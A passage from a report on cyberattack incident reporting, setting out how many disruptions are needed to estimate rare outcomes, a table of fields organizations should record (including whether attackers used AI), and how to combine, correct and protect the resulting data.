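An assessor would need about 1,600 comparable disruptions to estimate a 1 percent chance to within half a percentage point. No single company will see that many, so organizations would have to report incidents in a common format and someone would have to combine the reports.

| What to record | What it would help estimate |
|---|---|
| Attacks that failed or stayed contained | How often attacks escalate |
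| What the attacker apparently wanted, with the evidence and a confidence level | The gap between intended and realized harm |
| Which organizations lost service, when, and through which dependency | How far and how fast disruptions spread |
| Losses to each organization, including customers and suppliers | Spillover |
| Deaths and injuries, including delayed effects | Harm that dollar figures miss |
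| Who shut systems down, and why | The share of harm that comes from precautions |
| What stopped the spread | The value of backups and manual operation |
| Whether the attacker used AI, and how investigators know | Uplift |

Contained attacks are the hardest to collect data on, because victims have little reason to report them. Reports of the same attack also need a shared label, so that analysts can add up its losses without counting a loss twice when both a supplier and a customer report it.

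First reports are often wrong, as the early loss estimates for the French supermarkets were, so organizations should update them after several months. A national database of who depends on whom would be some of the most useful information to have, but publishing it would help attackers. Idaho National Laboratory warns about the same problem within a single company. The agency that holds the records could publish escalation rates and loss distributions by industry and keep the individual dependencies confidential.
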